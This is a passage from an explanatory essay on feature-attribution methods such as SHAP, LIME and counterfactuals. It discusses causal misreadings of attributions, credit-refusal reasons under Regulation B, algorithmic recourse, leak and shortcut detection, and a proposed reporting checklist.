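In the first experiment, with 93 people, the prediction alone did not significantly change the recommendations, but adding the explanations raised them for most factors. The exceptions were the degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already recommended. The explanations did not significantly change how well people expected the factors to predict salary. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations specifically changed beliefs about causes. A non-significant difference between groups of about 30 is weak evidence of no difference, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 271 people.

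To test a correction, the second experiment also gave some participants a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations do not show what causes a higher salary. People who saw the explanations with this note gave recommendations no stronger than those of people who saw only the prediction. The original effect was small, with group differences accounting for about 3% of the variation in the first experiment.

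A counterfactual is more like advice than a ranking or a curve is, so these results may not apply to other displays. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) reviews earlier, related studies of data plots. In those studies, people seemed to infer causes more from bar charts than from scatter plots, and people who filtered data tended to infer causes from simple bar and line charts of correlations.

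SHAP values often appear as bars too. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared bar charts with two more elaborate displays in experiments with 546 people. The questions covered the size, sign and sum of the contributions. Bar charts worked as well as waterfall plots, which stack the contributions from the average prediction to the final one, and seemingly better than force plots, which show the contributions pushing the prediction up or down. The experiments did not test whether readers interpret the bars as causes.

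### How papers word their findings

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three kinds of statement that it reports from published applied papers:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.
- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

The survey does not name or count any papers that make these statements. It draws on 105 works, chosen mainly for their coverage of attribution methods and how to evaluate them, so it is not evidence of how common such wording is in medicine or social science.

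For the patient with a dose of 4, the first statement can be true in a narrow sense, because entering 4 instead of the average dose raises the model's output by 2. The second is false for the marginal Shapley value, which is 2, because one more unit of dose raises the prediction by only 0.5. The third is also wrong, because it would make the dose the most important influence on the disease, which the dose does not affect. The survey's conclusion that no standard method supports any of these statements without strong assumptions is therefore too strict. LIME's coefficient of 0.5 even supports the second statement for this linear model.

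Some papers introduce the tools in causal language. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (2024) says influential features can reveal "key causal connections to the prediction" and calls the process causal inference. In medicine and economics, causal inference usually means estimating effects on real outcomes, not on predictions.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues make a stronger claim about models that predict which software files contain bugs. They write that engineers could easily reduce the bugs if they knew why a model flagged a file. This could work if the explanation identified the faulty line. But if the model flagged the file for being long, splitting the file in two would change the prediction and might leave the bug in place. The group's evidence that explanations are useful in software engineering also comes from the views of the researchers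 who did the original studies.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In lending, explanations of predictions go directly to the people affected. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The regulation's official commentary describes two ways of choosing these reasons from a credit score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. The lender must give the actual reasons even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. These rules require a description of the score, so a lender can comply without knowing what causes people to repay.

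The equations from the blood-pressure example can also describe an invented lender. Let S be spare income, B savings and Y how reliably a person repays. D is the credit limit on the person's other cards, which other lenders set after seeing how reliably the person repays. All four are shifted so that their average is 0. The score is again B + 0.5D, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.

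An applicant with savings of −1 and a credit limit of −3 on other cards scores −2.5. Compared with the average applicant, the low limit reduces the score by 1.5 points and the low savings reduce it by 1 point, so the low limit is the first reason. For a linear score, these reductions are the marginal Shapley values with their signs reversed.

The choice of comparison can change the order of the reasons. Suppose a stricter lender requires a score of 3, and another applicant has savings of −1 and a limit of −1.8. Compared with all applicants, this applicant falls short by 1 point on savings and 0.9 on the limit, so savings come first. But applicants who score exactly 3 average 1.33 points from savings and 1.67 from the limit. Compared with them, the applicant falls short by 2.33 points on savings and 2.57 on the limit, so the limit comes first.

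The first applicant needs 2.5 more points, and could get them in several ways:

| Action | Change in the score | Change in reliability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Get another lender to raise the credit limit by 5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Save 1.25 more | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Raise spare income by 1.56 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Acting on the top reason would get the applicant approved without making repayment more likely. The score would predict average reliability, but the expected value would still be −2.5. If many applicants did this, the lender would lose money and some borrowers would take on debts they could not repay. Raising spare income would help, but spare income is not in the score, so it cannot appear among the reasons.

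Research on algorithmic recourse is about what rejected people can do to get a different decision. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) warns that counterfactual explanations rest on correlations in the training data, and cites work by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues on the danger of recommending changes that have no causal effect. Karimi and colleagues propose recommending actions instead of altered records, and using a causal model to work out their consequences. Under an ordinary counterfactual that changes only savings, this applicant would need to save 2.5 more. Under the causal calculation, the applicant would need to save only 1.25 more, because higher savings also make the applicant more reliable, which leads other lenders to raise the credit limit.

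Their approach still permits the first action in the table, since a higher limit raises the score. Gunnar König and colleagues therefore propose recommending only actions that improve the actual outcome, here reliability. This would protect both the lender and the applicant, but it requires knowing what makes people repay. Both proposals depend on a causal model that a lender cannot build from its data alone.

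Applicants may also want reasons so that they can contest a decision. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations against the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Two thought SHAP explanations might be misleading, while one thought they made the model understandable. Another comment was that customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to inquire further. For example, if the lender had recorded the wrong credit limit, the list of reasons would direct the applicant to the error, which could be corrected without knowing how credit limits relate to repayment.

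### Uses that need no claim about the outcome

Model developers can use the results in the same way. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) describes explanations of outcome predictions as answers to a prognostic question, which is what drives the predicted risk. That is the right question for a developer looking for mistakes in a model.

One such mistake is a leak, where the training data contain information that will not be available when people use the model. Suppose the hospital wants to use f = B + 0.5D at diagnosis, before a doctor has prescribed anything. The dose has a permutation score of 3, so the model depends heavily on a value that does not exist yet. If nobody noticed and the software filled in the average dose for every patient, the mean squared error would be 2, compared with 0.5 in tests on old records. Retraining without the dose would reduce it to 1. To recognize the leak, the developer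 needs to know when the hospital records the dose, but not whether the dose affects the disease.

A model may also rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label only in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a test of whether an attribution method can find one. Researchers insert a shortcut into the training texts, such as a word that occurs only with one label, and confirm that the trained model relies on it. They then check whether the method ranks that word among the most important. The researchers therefore know that the model uses the word, which they could not learn by asking people which words ought to matter.

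This defence is convincing. In the pneumonia model, a display did expose a dangerous pattern, the negative asthma term. But a display helps only if someone recognises that the pattern is wrong, and few people would have questioned the false benefit of advertising in the simulated subscription business. Explanations can also make people less critical. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on an AI system whether or not its decisions were correct.

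### A checklist for reporting attributions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes that studies report ten items whenever they use attributions. It offers the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard:

- **The question.** The model and the exact output it explains; what counts as a feature and how the authors processed the display; and the baseline.
- **The method.** How the method fills in missing features; the path or the sampling of coalitions; which mathematical conditions the method satisfies; and the approximation error, with random seeds where relevant.
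- **The evidence.** The result of a randomisation test; at least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability; and the known failure modes that apply.

The items on method would prevent some of the confusion described earlier. A reader who sees a contribution of 0.53 for salt would learn that it came from the conditional version, and that the marginal version might give a different number. A reader of an X-ray heatmap would learn that the baseline was black, so black pixels could not have received any credit.

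The checklist would do less against causal misreading, which it covers only through its last item, failure modes. Authors could easily omit the warning, as the checklist's own worked example does. In the example, SHAP's method for trees is used to explain the predictions of a loan-default model with 14 features. The example reports 1,000 reference cases, an infidelity of 0.012 (a measure of how far the attributions miss real changes in the prediction) and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. It lists only this correlation under failure modes. A study could report all of this and still leave readers thinking that customers would be less likely to default if they lowered a debt-to-income ratio that had a high attribution score.

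A warning would probably help, judging by Tešić and Hahn's note, but people in the chatbot experiment still got half or more of the unanswerable questions wrong after the limits were explained to them. Authors could also state when each feature was recorded relative to the target, and whether they claim that changing the feature would change the outcome. In the blood-pressure example, the recording times would reveal the problem with the dose, which comes after the diagnosis. They would not explain the zero for salt, because salt intake and blood pressure both come before the diagnosis. The reader would also have to know that salt intake affects blood pressure.
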